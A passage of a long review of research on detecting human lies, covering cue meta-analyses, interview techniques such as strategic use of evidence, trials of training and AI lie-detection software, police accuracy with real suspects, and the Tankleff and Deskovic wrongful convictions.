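Ten Brinke's result fits a wider complaint about the field. Levine calls research on cues a "poster child" for the replication crisis, the discovery that many published social science findings do not hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. He accuses researchers in the field of "p-hacking", or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, and of fitting elaborate equations without testing them on new data.

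In 2015 Charles Bond, Levine and Hartwig pointed out that the longer researchers had studied a cue to deception, the smaller its average effect tended to be. This is a warning sign, because one would expect the same pattern if early studies reported lucky results and later ones corrected them. In 2018 Levine argued that the accumulated data contradict central parts of every major theory of cues. In his view, the theories survive because their supporters can always point to individual studies that agree with them.

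Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to investigate how the published effects could have become exaggerated. He concluded that small studies, few estimates per cue and publication bias (the tendency for significant results to be published while others are not) may together have greatly inflated many of the estimates.

The samples in Hartwig and Bond's 2014 analysis averaged 64 speakers. With 32 liars and 32 truth-tellers, a difference between the groups has to be about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.10 standard deviations, the median in DePaulo's data, most studies will find nothing significant. The few that do will report an effect at least five times too large, and if journals mainly publish those few, an average of the published results will be badly wrong. A meta-analysis cannot fully correct this because it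 will also lack the missing studies.

Luke also argues that if strong cues existed, researchers would probably have found them by now. His criticism supports the view that weak cues limit accuracy, and suggests that the cues may be even weaker than the lens equation assumes. But it poses a problem for the claim that people's intuitions are sound, because researchers and editors have intuitions about liars too. If they are more willing to believe and publish results that match those intuitions, the published cues will resemble the ones people use to judge others, even where real liars don't show them.

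### The defence of nonverbal cues

Some psychologists think the field has given up on behaviour too soon. In *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) argue that critics have read too much into DePaulo's meta-analysis, which examined behaviours one at a time, and mostly in people with little to gain or lose by lying. Few of its studies measured facial expressions of emotion directly. Matsumoto and Wilson disclose that they work for Humintell, a company that provides training in behavioural indicators.

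DePaulo's own data give some support to their point about stakes. When speakers were highly motivated to be believed, liars' voices were higher-pitched than truth tellers' by 0.59 standard deviations, while the difference among less motivated speakers was close to zero. Nervousness showed a similar pattern. If this is right, lies to the police should be easier to detect than lies in a laboratory.

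When Hartwig and Bond compared combinations of cues in 2014, lies were about equally detectable whether speakers were highly motivated (a correlation of 0.55), moderately motivated (0.48) or not specially motivated (0.54). The 16 highly motivated samples consisted mostly of people lying to cover up a crime. Strong emotion made no significant difference either, probably because tense situations affect honest people too. Matsumoto and Wilson reply that the analysis concerned groups of cues, so stakes could still affect particular behaviours. That is fair, but it matters more to an officer whether the lies become easier to detect overall.

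The case for looking at behaviours in combination is stronger, because the equations are more accurate than single cues. Matsumoto and Wilson cite the 68% figure as evidence for clusters of nonverbal behaviour. However, on average almost half of the cues in those studies concerned what people said, and only about 20% were visible. The mix of cues made no significant difference to accuracy, so the result does not count against nonverbal behaviour, but it gives little indication of how well an officer could do by watching alone.

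The most disputed cues are micro-expressions, very brief facial expressions that supposedly reveal an emotion the person is trying to hide. In early accounts, they lasted about a twenty-fifth of a second. When researchers finally tested the idea, they found that micro-expressions were rare, making up about 2% of all expressions in one study. Their first results on whether micro-expressions could separate liars from truth tellers were inconclusive.

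David Matsumoto and Hyisung Hwang tried a broader definition of microexpressions in 2018. They filmed short interviews, modelled on a security checkpoint, with people some of whom had a malicious plan to conceal. Expressions shorter than a fifth of a second hardly ever occurred, but counting those lasting up to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 seconds did distinguish liars from truth tellers. Liars also showed more negative expressions on the questions they had to lie about than on the others, and truth tellers did not. Comparing each person's own answers helps to deal with the objection that some people are more nervous than others.

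This is some of the little evidence about plans not yet carried out, but it only weakly supports using micro-expressions in practice. Half a second is more than ten times the original duration, and trying several cut-offs gives a study more chances to find a difference. The researchers also coded the faces from recordings, whereas an officer would have to notice the same movements live, while listening and thinking of the next question. The experiment does not show that officers can do this or that training would enable them to.

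Matsumoto and Wilson say that an indicator shows only that something is on a person's mind besides the words being spoken. A flash of anger might mean that the person is lying or that they resent the question. Matsumoto and Wilson recommend using such signs as a reason to ask more, and a cue can be much less reliable for that purpose than for deciding that someone is a liar. They add that verbal cues such as contradictions are ambiguous in the same way. The two sides also agree about gaze. In a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Matsumoto calls the belief that liars avoid eye contact "more a myth than reality".

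### What professionals and researchers believe

The myth is common. A survey in 58 countries asked people how they could tell that someone was lying, and in 51 of them the most frequent answer involved gaze. People also mention fidgeting, shifting posture and other signs of nerves. In surveys, including one that Glynis Bogaard and colleagues published in 2016, police officers give much the same answers as the public, and so do social workers, teachers and professional investors. Prisoners' beliefs about cues differ considerably from those of other groups.

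Many people also expect lies to be less plausible or consistent than the truth, and this belief has somewhat better support. The mistaken beliefs are mostly about visible signs of nervousness that an officer can easily write down as grounds for suspicion.

Researchers hold different beliefs from the police, but they also disagree among themselves. Fifty people who had published on cues to deception answered a survey about eight of the most commonly studied cues. The only point on which more than 80% agreed was that liars and truth tellers do not differ in how much they avert their gaze. About 70% thought that liars give fewer details, and a similar share thought that nervous behaviour does not help to identify liars. Three quarters said that micro-expressions had little or no scientific support as an explanation of how people reveal that they are lying.

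The researchers' answers do not fully match the data either. In DePaulo's meta-analysis, nervousness distinguished liars from truth tellers almost as well as detail did (0.27 against 0.30), yet most of the researchers accepted detail as a cue and rejected nervousness. Later work on what liars say may have influenced them. The survey was also limited, since 72 of the 122 researchers invited did not take part and broad questions can hide agreement about particular circumstances. Still, an agency that lists behavioural signs in its manual cannot claim that the field as a whole supports the list.

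### Whether correct beliefs improve judgement

People don't seem to judge others by the signs they name in surveys, so correcting their beliefs may not help. Gaze is the most common answer, but eye contact had a weaker link with actual judgements than most of the cues Hartwig and Bond examined. People were influenced much more by how plausible a story was and how sure the speaker sounded. They may explain their judgements with a familiar theory of guilt and shame because they have little access to how they made them.

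Teaching people the real cues to deception has improved their accuracy slightly or not at all. In a 2005 experiment by Levine and colleagues, people taught false cues improved slightly, as did people taught real ones. The lesson may simply have made both groups try harder.

Hartwig and Bond doubt that professionals would do much better by relying more on intuition, because the cues would still be weak. They argue that intuitive judgements follow the real cues better than stated beliefs do, but intuition already produces the 54% average. Some psychologists have proposed that people detect lies better unconsciously than when asked directly whether someone is lying. Levine, in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection…* (2019), finds the evidence unconvincing, partly because the studies compare results measured in different ways.

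Correct beliefs can still prevent some mistakes. A detective who knows that gaze is almost unrelated to honesty has one less reason to suspect someone who looks at the floor. But knowing a real cue is much less useful than one might expect. An officer may know that liars tend to give fewer details without knowing how many details this witness would have given in a truthful answer to the same question.

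## Trials of training, questioning methods and software

If weak cues are the main limit on accuracy, as Hartwig and Bond concluded, interviewers might gain less from learning to read behaviour than from asking questions that liars and truth tellers answer differently. Researchers have tested both approaches, as well as software that produces an assessment people can compare with their own. As in the earlier experiments, most of the liars in these trials had little to lose.

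### What training achieves

A 2012 meta-analysis of 16 training studies found an average effect size of about 0.5. A larger meta-analysis in 2016, covering 30 controlled studies and 3,614 participants, found an average effect size of 0.33. It included unpublished work and 13 studies missing from the earlier analysis. Those 13 studies alone showed almost no benefit (0.08).

Converting an effect size into percentage points requires knowing how much judges' scores vary. In *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection* (Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2007), police officers each judged 12 interviews, and their scores had a standard deviation of 16 or 17 points. At that standard deviation, training's effect size of 0.33 equals a gain of between five and six points. The training studies used about 20 statements on average. On a test of that length, luck alone produces a standard deviation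 of 11 points, which would make the gain nearer four. Training therefore raises the usual accuracy of 54% to between 58% and 60%.

The benefit depended heavily on what people learned:

| Content of the training | Studies | Effect size | Rough gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on whether each judgement was right | 4 | 0.19 | 2–3 |
| Visible behaviour and tone of voice | 10 | 0.28 | 3–5 |
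| A combination of approaches | 9 | 0.34 | 4–6 |
| What the speaker says | 7 | 0.65 | 7–11 |

Sessions of 20 minutes or less had no effect on average, and neither did lectures without written instructions. Most of the trainees were students. Results varied widely between studies of the same programme. Training in the Reid Technique, an interrogation method popular in the United States, made people much less accurate in an experiment that used interviews about a mock crime (−0.67) and much more accurate in one that used interviews with suspects in real theft cases (1.26).

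In the 11 of the 30 studies that reported truths and lies separately, training improved lie accuracy (0.42) but hardly changed truth accuracy (0.06). If the trainees had merely become more suspicious, they would have recognised fewer truths, so on average they probably got better at telling the two apart. Programmes that taught signs of honesty raised truth accuracy much more (0.78), but part of that gain may come from a bias towards answering "truth". In 2009 Jaume Masip and colleagues taught some people worthless signs of lying and others worthless signs of honesty. The first group began to answer "lie" more often, and the second group began to answer "truth" more often.

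Training programmes on what speakers say mostly teach features that are more common in true accounts, such as reported conversations, spontaneous corrections and admitted gaps in memory. Many of these features come from criteria-based content analysis, a checklist that courts in many countries accept. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, describe it as probably the most widely used method of lie detection in the world. They also report that an assessor who set the threshold to catch 95% of lies would reject 75% of true statements, and one who wrongly rejected only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies. Both pairs of figures correspond to a d′ of about 1, which allows at most 69% accuracy when half the statements are lies.

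### Withholding evidence

Interviewers can also try to make liars give themselves away. In the strategic use of evidence, an interviewer withholds what they already know about the events until the suspect has given an account.

Suppose someone has stolen a laptop from a library office, and a camera recorded a student in the corridor outside. If the interviewer begins with the recording, a guilty student can say he was looking for the toilet. So the interviewer holds it back and asks the student to describe his afternoon, then which parts of the building he visited, then whether he went near the offices. A guilty student may well say he never left the reading room, while an innocent one has no reason to avoid the subject and will probably mention the corridor. The interviewer then says that somebody saw the student near the offices, and later produces the recording. A guilty student who denied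 leaving the reading room now has to contradict the evidence or change his story.

The psychologist Maria Hartwig tested the method in her doctoral thesis, *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (2005). She first let 30 experienced police officers question mock suspects however they liked, and they were right 56.7% of the time. In a later trial, published as *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag, Strömwall and a colleague, 2006), 82 police trainees each interviewed one mock suspect. Those who had learned to use the evidence strategically were right 85.4% of the time (35 of 41), compared with 56.1% (23 of 41) for the others. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when the interviewer had this training. Guilty suspects reported planning how to seem truthful, whereas innocent ones mostly said they had told it as it happened, apparently trusting that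 their innocence would show.

People who only watch such interviews benefit less. In another of Hartwig's experiments, observers were right 61.7% of the time when the interviewer disclosed the evidence late and 42.9% when the interviewer disclosed it early. Much of that gap is due to below-chance accuracy with early disclosure. Sandham (2020), in *Improving professional observers veracity judgments*, showed interviews to 30 serving officers, who were right 68% of the time when the interviewer had used the related "tactical" use of evidence method.

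Brennen and Magnussen consider strategic use of evidence the most promising method that people can apply without computers. Across the experiments they review, disclosing the evidence late and gradually led liars to contradict it far more often. Innocent people contradict it too, for instance because they forget, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate further. The method also requires reliable evidence, so an inspector cannot use it if they know nothing about a traveller except what the traveller says.

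### Making lies harder to tell

Lying usually takes more thought than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent, hold back what really happened and check whether the interviewer believes it. The cognitive approach to lie detection is based on the idea that if the interviewer makes the task harder, a liar should struggle more than a truth teller.

One questioning method is to ask people to tell their story backwards. Vrij and colleagues tried this with 80 students at a British university. Half of them played Connect 4 with a stranger called Sam. Sam left briefly to take a phone call, someone came in to wipe the blackboard, and someone else came looking for a wallet, which turned out to be missing £10. The other students took the £10, read a description of these events and claimed to have been playing the game.

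A police officer asked some of the students to tell the story from the beginning, which a liar could do by reciting the description. The officer told the others to tell it backwards, starting with entering the interview room. A liar then had to work back from the accusation through the wallet, the blackboard and the phone call, with no memory of the game to draw on. In the reverse-order interviews, liars reported fewer things they had heard (about five, compared with about nine for truth tellers), hesitated more and spoke more slowly. When students told the story forwards, the only clear difference was that liars moved their hands and fingers less.

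Police officers then watched the recordings. The 31 who saw backwards interviews were right 58% of the time, and the 24 who saw ordinary ones 46%. This 12-point difference probably exaggerates the benefit, because judges normally average 54%, only four points below the officers who saw backwards interviews. Each group saw only 12 suspects, and those in the ordinary interviews may have been unusually hard to read.

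An interviewer can also ask questions that a liar has not prepared for. Suppose two colleagues falsely claim to have had lunch together. They have probably agreed on what they ate and talked about. The interviewer separates them and asks each to sketch the restaurant, marking their table, the door and who sat where. Two people who really had lunch there can draw this from memory, but the liars have to make it up on the spot, so their sketches may not match.

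Interviewers can apply the same technique to plans. Someone lying about the reason for a trip will have that reason ready, but may not have an account of how they planned the trip. In one trial, police investigators who had learned to ask about planning correctly judged whether people's stated intentions were true 65% of the time, compared with 55% for untrained colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant.

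Researchers disagree about how well the cognitive approach works overall. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) combined results from studies of the approach in *A cognitive approach to lie detection* and reported an overall accuracy of 71%. The approach identified 67% of truths, compared with 57% for standard interviews. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) reanalysed the same data in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* and found a much smaller advantage. They objected that the original analysis had mixed people's judgements with classifications by statistical formulas, relied on unreliable data and benefited from "aberrant controls". The 46% in the backwards experiment illustrates the last problem, because an unusual comparison group can make a modest result look impressive.

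Mac Giolla and Luke's *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (2020) is probably the most useful analysis for deciding whether to adopt the approach. It included only judgements made by people, which were 60% accurate on average. Correcting for publication bias reduced this to 55%, with a confidence interval from 49% to 61%. Observers who knew what to look for were 76% accurate, compared with 52% for those who did not.

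The 76% result is much better, but Brennen and Magnussen give a reason to doubt that it would hold outside the laboratory. A person who knows that lies tend to be shorter and judges a series of statements soon learns what counts as short in that series, but a detective usually has only one statement to judge. Brennen and Magnussen suggest giving each judge one statement, or reanalysing old experiments using only each judge's first answer.

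### Asking for details that can be checked

A detailed lie is more convincing, but an investigator can check the details and find them false. The verifiability approach assumes that liars therefore avoid details that someone could check.

Suppose a detective asks two burglary suspects where they were between seven and nine in the evening and tells them that the police may check their answers. One suspect describes a long walk, the cold, a barking dog and a quarrel that was on his mind. The other says that he bought a train ticket with his bank card, rang his sister from the platform and met a neighbour on the way home. Both answers are detailed, but the police can check the second against the card records, the phone records and the neighbour's account. The detective counts the checkable details and treats the second answer as more likely to be true, before anyone has checked them.

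A meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2020), found that truth tellers give more checkable details, with an effect size of 0.49, but found no good evidence that liars give more uncheckable ones. By the formula from the first section, a judge who used only this cue, and used it perfectly, would be about 60% accurate. The effect was larger for alibis, which is encouraging for police work, but smaller when people had an incentive to seem credible, as suspects do.

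Brennen and Magnussen note that the psychologists who proposed the approach took part in many of the studies with the largest effects, and that nobody had yet tested it in the field. There is also no known minimum number of checkable details below which a detective should suspect a lie. An innocent person who spent the evening alone at home may have none. Asking for such details is easier to defend than counting them, because the police can then check them.

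### Experts who were almost always right

The most striking results come from experiments in which professionals questioned people who might have cheated. *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports that one expert judged all 33 interviews correctly, and that five other experts then judged 97.8% of 89 interviews correctly. These accuracy rates are far higher than any in the experiments with passive observers, which suggests that those experiments may have tested the wrong skill.

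Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, describes the researchers' method. Students took a difficult quiz for cash prizes, each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. When the experimenter left the room, the students could look at the answers. An interrogator who trained police and military staff then interviewed each student for about four minutes. He asked how they had known the answers they got right, how someone might cheat, and what they thought their partner would say. He warned that cheating to sabotage the study would lead to an investigation, but said that cheating for the money wouldn't be so bad.

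Only four of the 33 students had cheated, so someone who called everybody honest would have been right 88% of the time. All four confessed, after which there was no lie left to detect. The expert's perfect score also rests on only these four cheats, and an interviewer who normally catches half of all cheats would catch all four about one time in sixteen.

The second experiment is stronger evidence. The five experts were US federal agents with different styles of questioning, and cheating had taken place in 40 of the 89 cases. The agents obtained 34 true confessions and no false ones. Someone who believed every confession and every denial would have been right in 83 cases, or 93.3%, while the agents were right in 87. Six cases of cheating ended without a confession, and the agents must have judged at least four of these correctly. That is impressive, but six cases are too few to show how well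 the agents can detect a lie that a suspect sticks to.

Students who watched the recordings were right 79.1% of the time for the first expert's interviews and 93.6% for a sample of the others. They would have scored almost exactly the same on that sample by believing whatever the suspect finally said. The experts therefore succeeded mostly by getting people to tell the truth, which others could then recognise, and this skill is more useful to an investigator than reading faces.

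This result may not carry over to serious crimes. The interviewers knew exactly what the students might have done and when, and a suspiciously good answer to a hard question gave them something to ask about. The students had little to lose by confessing, whereas a murder suspect has strong reasons to keep lying, and pressure that makes a guilty suspect confess may also make an innocent one confess. Six hand-picked experts are also weak evidence of how ordinary officers would perform. There were no novice interviewers for comparison, so it is hard to know how many of the students would have confessed to anyone who asked the same questions.

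*Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) reports a separate series of experiments in which changing the interview questions moved accuracy from 32% to 73%. Some questions led federal investigators to do worse than chance but did not mislead students in the same way, so experience can evidently make a badly chosen question more harmful.

### A workshop for detectives

A method that works for the researchers who invented it may still be hard to teach. *Translating theory into practice*, by Vrij, Leal and colleagues, describes a one-day workshop for 27 British detectives with an average of 19 years' service. The detectives spent an hour on common mistakes in lie detection and four and a half hours on ten techniques from the cognitive approach. Each interviewed one mock suspect in the morning, before the training, and another in the afternoon.

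| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements correct | 16 of 27 (59%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| Lies recognised | 2 of 13 (15%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Truths recognised | 14 of 14 | 13 of 13 |

The improvement amounts to four more correct judgements. The study had no control group, and the detectives had already done one such interview that day, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated truth tellers slightly more honest after the training (85, up from 80) and liars clearly less honest (64, down from 75), so they did not just become more suspicious.

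The detectives also overestimated how much they had used the techniques. The researchers checked the transcripts for four of them: having interviewees tell the story backwards, draw a sketch, answer questions about where things were, and hear an example of a detailed statement before giving their own. Twenty-six of the 27 detectives thought they had used at least one, but only 18 had used any in the way the workshop taught. On average they believed they had used 2.6 of the four, but had used about one.

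The techniques seemed to help the detectives who did use them. Questions based on the techniques drew about 11 details each, compared with fewer than two for other questions, and detectives who used the techniques more were more accurate (a correlation of 0.44). Many questions did not address what the liars and truth tellers had done differently. In one scenario, the truth tellers had spent 15 minutes in a restaurant, while the liars had gone in but not stayed. More than half of the questions were about what happened before the suspect went in, when both groups had done the same things. Some detectives asked for the layout of the restaurant, which the liars had also seen.

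A police force that asked its officers whether they were using their training would therefore get a misleading answer, and would have to read or listen to their interviews to find out. More practice may help too. In *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use of evidence*, Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026) had trainees practise on suspects played by a language model, and report preliminary evidence that the skill carried over to interviews with human mock suspects.

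### Software as a second opinion

Software can compare a statement with thousands of others, which no detective can do. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which a program trained on interview transcripts classified 77% correctly, compared with 55% for lay judges and 59% for experts. The interviews included unexpected questions, so the program also had the benefit of good questioning. Such programs often do much worse on kinds of statement they weren't trained on.

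General-purpose language models have done no better than people when researchers simply ask them who is lying. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models 700 human statements, including hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and denials of cheating. Half were lies. Each model judged every statement using each of seven theories of deception, with and without relevant passages from the theorists' writings. The models were right in 54.6% of 39,200 judgements, almost exactly the human average, and the passages made no difference to their accuracy.

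The choice of theory changed the models' bias far more than their accuracy. They judged 32% of statements true under the verifiability approach and 88% under truth-default theory, but accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% for all seven theories. Similarly, learning worthless cues changes people's bias without improving their accuracy. The four models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might do better. They were also given only the text, with no examples of known truths and lies. In research that Markowitz and Levine review, models generally did better after seeing such examples, and GPT-4o reached nearly 80% accuracy on statements from real trials.

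Even a very accurate program would help only if people took its advice. Loconte and colleagues tested this with 373 members of the public, who read statements about operations, car accidents and missed deadlines at work. Beside each statement, they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI lie detector. The researchers had made up the ratings so that the "AI" was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. Participants then gave their own rating on the same scale.

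The researchers scored these ratings by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher honesty rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Like d′, AUC is not affected by bias.

| | AI alone | People with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Weak AI | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People with the accurate AI did far better than people with the weak one, so its advice helped them, but they would have done even better by copying it. If their ratings followed normal curves with equal spread, 0.76 would correspond to a d′ of about 1 and 0.57 to about 0.25, the usual level for people without help.

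Participants were especially reluctant to accept accusations. On average, they moved the accurate AI's rating 17 points out of 100 towards "truth" when it rated a statement as a lie, but only 3 points towards "lie" when it rated a statement as true. They also departed further from its accusations when it was more confident. Some of this effect is unavoidable because a rating at the end of the scale can move in only one direction, but that cannot explain why their final ratings separated truths from lies less well. Overconfidence probably contributed, since even participants with the accurate AI tended to think they were slightly better at the task than it was.

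An earlier experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere had a worse outcome. Participants described either their own plans for the coming week or someone else's plans as if they were their own. A program told the two apart 69% of the time. When people could adjust or overrule its answers, accuracy fell to about chance.

Police officers and members of the public might respond differently to a program's accusations, since the investigators in the confession experiments leaned towards guilt. How an agency introduces the software could also matter. In a 2024 experiment by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, people who chose to see a lie detector's predictions were more likely to go along with its accusations than people who saw them automatically. An officer who consults such a program because a suspect already seems dishonest may therefore be the least likely to question a false accusation.

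## Police judgements of real suspects

Most of the liars in laboratory experiments are students who face no real penalty if caught. "The 'guilty' people had nothing at stake," Joseph Buckley, president of John E. Reid and Associates, which trains police officers to judge suspects by their behaviour, told Knowable Magazine. If suspects who fear prison show more signs of lying than students do, the laboratory average of 54% is too low an estimate of detectives' accuracy.

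Experimenters can offer volunteers a small prize for a convincing lie, but they cannot ethically threaten them with anything like a prison sentence. Vrij notes in *Why Professionals Fail to Catch Liars and How They Can Improve* that student volunteers also differ from police suspects in being more intelligent on average, which may affect how they lie, and that they usually lie about other things, such as their attitude to the death penalty. Recordings of real police interviews offer a fairer test, but researchers then have to work out which statements were lies.

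### The Kent recordings

Mann, Vrij and Bull (2002), in *Suspects, Lies, and Videotape*, studied recordings of 16 suspects whom detectives in Kent, England, had interviewed about serious crimes such as murder, rape and arson. They used only passages where forensic evidence or reliable witnesses showed whether the suspect was lying. They also matched each suspect's lies with truths of a similar kind. One man, for example, truthfully described in detail how he had helped to kill someone, and later denied any part in the crime.

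When they lied, the suspects paused more and blinked less, and the men moved their hands and arms less. The suspects did not look away or fidget more. People tend to blink more when they are nervous and less when they are thinking hard, so Vrij suggests that the effort of lying affected these suspects more than the fear of being caught. Many suspects in serious cases have been through police interviews before.

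The same team then showed 99 police officers clips containing 54 truths and lies by real suspects. The officers were right 65% of the time. If they recognised truths and lies about equally well, their d′ was about 0.8, above the laboratory average of 0.24. None belonged to a group that earlier research had identified as unusually good at detecting lies.

Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004), in *Detecting true lies*, also asked the officers which cues they used. Those who mentioned the suspect's story tended to be more accurate, and those who mentioned gaze aversion or fidgeting tended to be less accurate. This is consistent with the earlier analysis, in which suspects did not look away or fidget more when lying. But the finding is a correlation, so it does not prove that officers would improve if they stopped watching suspects' eyes. Officers who considered themselves experienced at interviewing suspects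 were also more accurate. Officers' confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy.

In a follow-up study published in 2006, experienced officers judged four sets of clips of real suspects on four separate occasions. *Just how good are police officers at detecting liars?* (Barrett, 2006) reports that the officers were right 72% of the time, recognising 70% of the truths and 73% of the lies. Those averages give a d′ of about 1.1. The officers thought they had done no better than chance, unlike the overconfident investigators in the confession experiments.

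Repeating the test also reduced the effect of luck on officers' scores. Individual scores ranged from 30% to 90% in the 2004 study, but from 62% to 82% over all four tests in the follow-up, where no officer did consistently very well or very badly. Vrij (2008), in *Detecting Lies and Deceit*, suggests that the remaining spread may mean some officers really are better than others, but acknowledges that more tests might narrow it further.

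### Doubts about the clips

These results are much better than those from the laboratory, but the lies may have been easier to judge. A lay comparison group would have helped to show whether the officers' skill or easier lies explained the difference. The researchers could not include one because of restrictions on who could watch the recordings.

Another weakness is that the studies used few suspects and are not independent. Vrij lists five studies with accuracy between 65% and 72%, all using clips from the Kent recordings. Still, chance in the selection of suspects probably does not explain the whole result. In the fifty-person experiment described earlier, the senders' scores had a standard deviation of 8 points. If suspects vary as much as that, the average for 16 suspects chosen at random would typically be off by about 2 points (8/√16), much less than the 11-point gap between 54% and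 65%.

But the researchers did not choose the clips at random. They needed provable lies, and a lie that witnesses or forensic evidence can expose may be clumsier than one that nobody can disprove. Pairing truths with lies creates another problem. Someone who assumes that suspects are guilty will believe the man who describes helping to kill someone and disbelieve his later denial, and will be right both times without having detected anything in the way he spoke. If many of the pairs were like this one, the presumption of guilt that misled investigators in the confession experiment would have helped the officers here.

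The truths on the tapes also came from guilty people, so the officers never had to judge an innocent suspect who was afraid of not being believed. Mistakes do the most harm in such cases. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who badly wanted to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying, although their lies were also slightly easier to detect. High stakes may therefore help police catch guilty suspects but also make them more likely to suspect innocent people. The Kent studies could only have measured the first effect.

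Studies with other recordings of real lies had mixed results. In one, 65 English officers watched six statements by a convicted murderer. He spoke Dutch, so they could judge only his manner. They were right 64% of the time, but results from one man are weak evidence of how well officers judge other suspects. Several detectives who had worked on his case had thought he was innocent. In another study, police officers watched televised appeals by people who had killed their own relatives, and were right 51% of the time. Accounts differ on whether the clips also included honest relatives. Vrij, who helped to run the study, writes that all the speakers lied. If so, the 51% is only how often the officers answered "lie".

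The findings may not apply to police everywhere. In Vrij's British studies, officers did not show the lie bias that researchers have often found among police elsewhere. He suggests this may be because British guidance on interviewing stresses keeping an open mind, while American manuals concentrate on breaking down a suspect's resistance.

### Police officers and students compared

Anyone can watch a televised appeal, so researchers can show the same ones to police officers and the public. Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft (2015), in *High stakes lies*, collected 36 appeals for help with missing or murdered relatives from news sites in five countries. In half of them, the speaker was involved in the crime and was later convicted. In the other half, a court convicted someone else, or the relative was found with no evidence of a crime. The researchers also required overwhelming evidence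 that the speaker was or was not involved.

The judges were 70 British police officers and 37 students, who skipped any case they recognised. The officers were right 72% of the time and the students 68%. This difference was statistically significant and came from the deceptive appeals, since the groups did not differ significantly on the honest ones.

| Recordings | Judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
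| Kent suspects, 2004 study | 99 police officers | 65% |
| Real suspects, four tests | Experienced police officers | 72% |
| One murderer, speaking Dutch | 65 English police officers | 64% |
| Appeals by relatives, earlier study | Police officers | 51% |
| Appeals by relatives, 2015 study | 70 police officers | 72% |
| Appeals by relatives, 2015 study | 37 students | 68% |

The students, who had no police experience, scored 14 points above the laboratory average and only four points below the officers. The high scores in the Kent studies may therefore be due more to the recordings than to the officers' skill.

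Experience did not explain the officers' small advantage either, since accuracy was unrelated to years of service and detectives who routinely interviewed suspects did no better than firearms officers who did not. Wright Whelan and colleagues suggest that training and a little exposure to known liars may teach officers to look for dishonesty, and that further experience adds nothing. The officers may also have been helped by memories of the cases from the news. Detectives recognised 3.5 of the appeals on average, firearms officers 2.4 and students 1.1. The judges left out the appeals they knew they recognised, but vaguer memories could have influenced their other answers.

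Most of the speakers seem to have been easy to read. The majority judgement was correct for 33 of the 36, and always correct when at least 75% of judges agreed. Judges were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which is unusual in this research. But the sample could not include killers who made a convincing appeal and escaped conviction. The researchers also told the judges how each speaker was related to the victim, so the judges could use what they knew about which relatives tend to commit such crimes. They may have been recognising a type of person or situation as much as detecting a lie.

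Even if the 72% accuracy rate is taken at face value, officers who performed as they did in the Kent follow-up would disbelieve three out of ten true statements.

### Two wrongful convictions

In September 1988, someone attacked Seymour and Arlene Tankleff in their home on Long Island, New York. Their 17-year-old son, Marty, called the emergency services. James McCready, the lead detective, arrived about an hour later. He told CBS News that Marty was sitting "as calm as calm could be", when he would have expected him to be crying and shaken. McCready also saw no sign of forced entry and wondered why the attacker had left Marty alive. He thought Marty was lying, and explained that he judged this less by what people say than by "the way in which it's said".

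McCready and his partner questioned Marty for hours in a small, windowless room. Marty reportedly said that he might have "blacked out" and committed the crimes, and McCready prepared a written confession. Marty immediately retracted the confession and never signed it, according to the Innocence Project's *Marty Tankleff thanks supporters, calls for state reforms*. A jury convicted him in 1990. According to the NZ Herald, the prosecution relied almost entirely on the confession, although the evidence at the scene did not match the weapons it described.

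A private investigator later traced a man who swore that he had driven two others to the area for what he thought was a burglary. The driver said they came back nervous and out of breath, and that he later saw one of them burning his clothes. By 2003, Tankleff's lawyers had new evidence from almost two dozen witnesses, according to Georgetown Law. An appeal court overturned Tankleff's conviction in December 2007, and the district attorney decided not to retry him.

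In November 1989, police in Peekskill, New York, found the body of Angela Correa, a 15-year-old who had been raped and strangled. Jeffrey Deskovic, a 16-year-old classmate, went to all three of her wakes and cried over her death. Police also learned that he had apparently not been at school between 3.30 and 4.30 pm, the estimated time of the murder, though Correa had left school by about 2.45. Then an offender profile from the New York City police seemed to fit him. Snyder, McQuillan and colleagues (2007), in *Report on the Conviction of Jeffrey Deskovic*, found that the profile was wrong in almost every respect and had led detectives to focus on him too early.

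Over the next few weeks, Deskovic met the detectives many times. He was eager to help, carried out his own "investigation" and brought them his notes. On 25 January 1990, they took him for a polygraph test without a parent or lawyer. The questioning continued on and off until five in the afternoon, when they told him he had failed the test. He confessed and ended up curled on the floor, and nobody recorded the questioning or the confession.

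Five weeks later, DNA tests showed that the semen in Correa's body was not his. The prosecutor suggested that it came from an unknown boyfriend or an accomplice, and a jury convicted Deskovic anyway. In 2006, a new district attorney agreed to compare the DNA with samples in criminal databases. It matched a man already serving a life sentence for another murder, who confessed and pleaded guilty. The ground truth is stronger here than in Tankleff's case, where the evidence pointing to other attackers came largely from witnesses.

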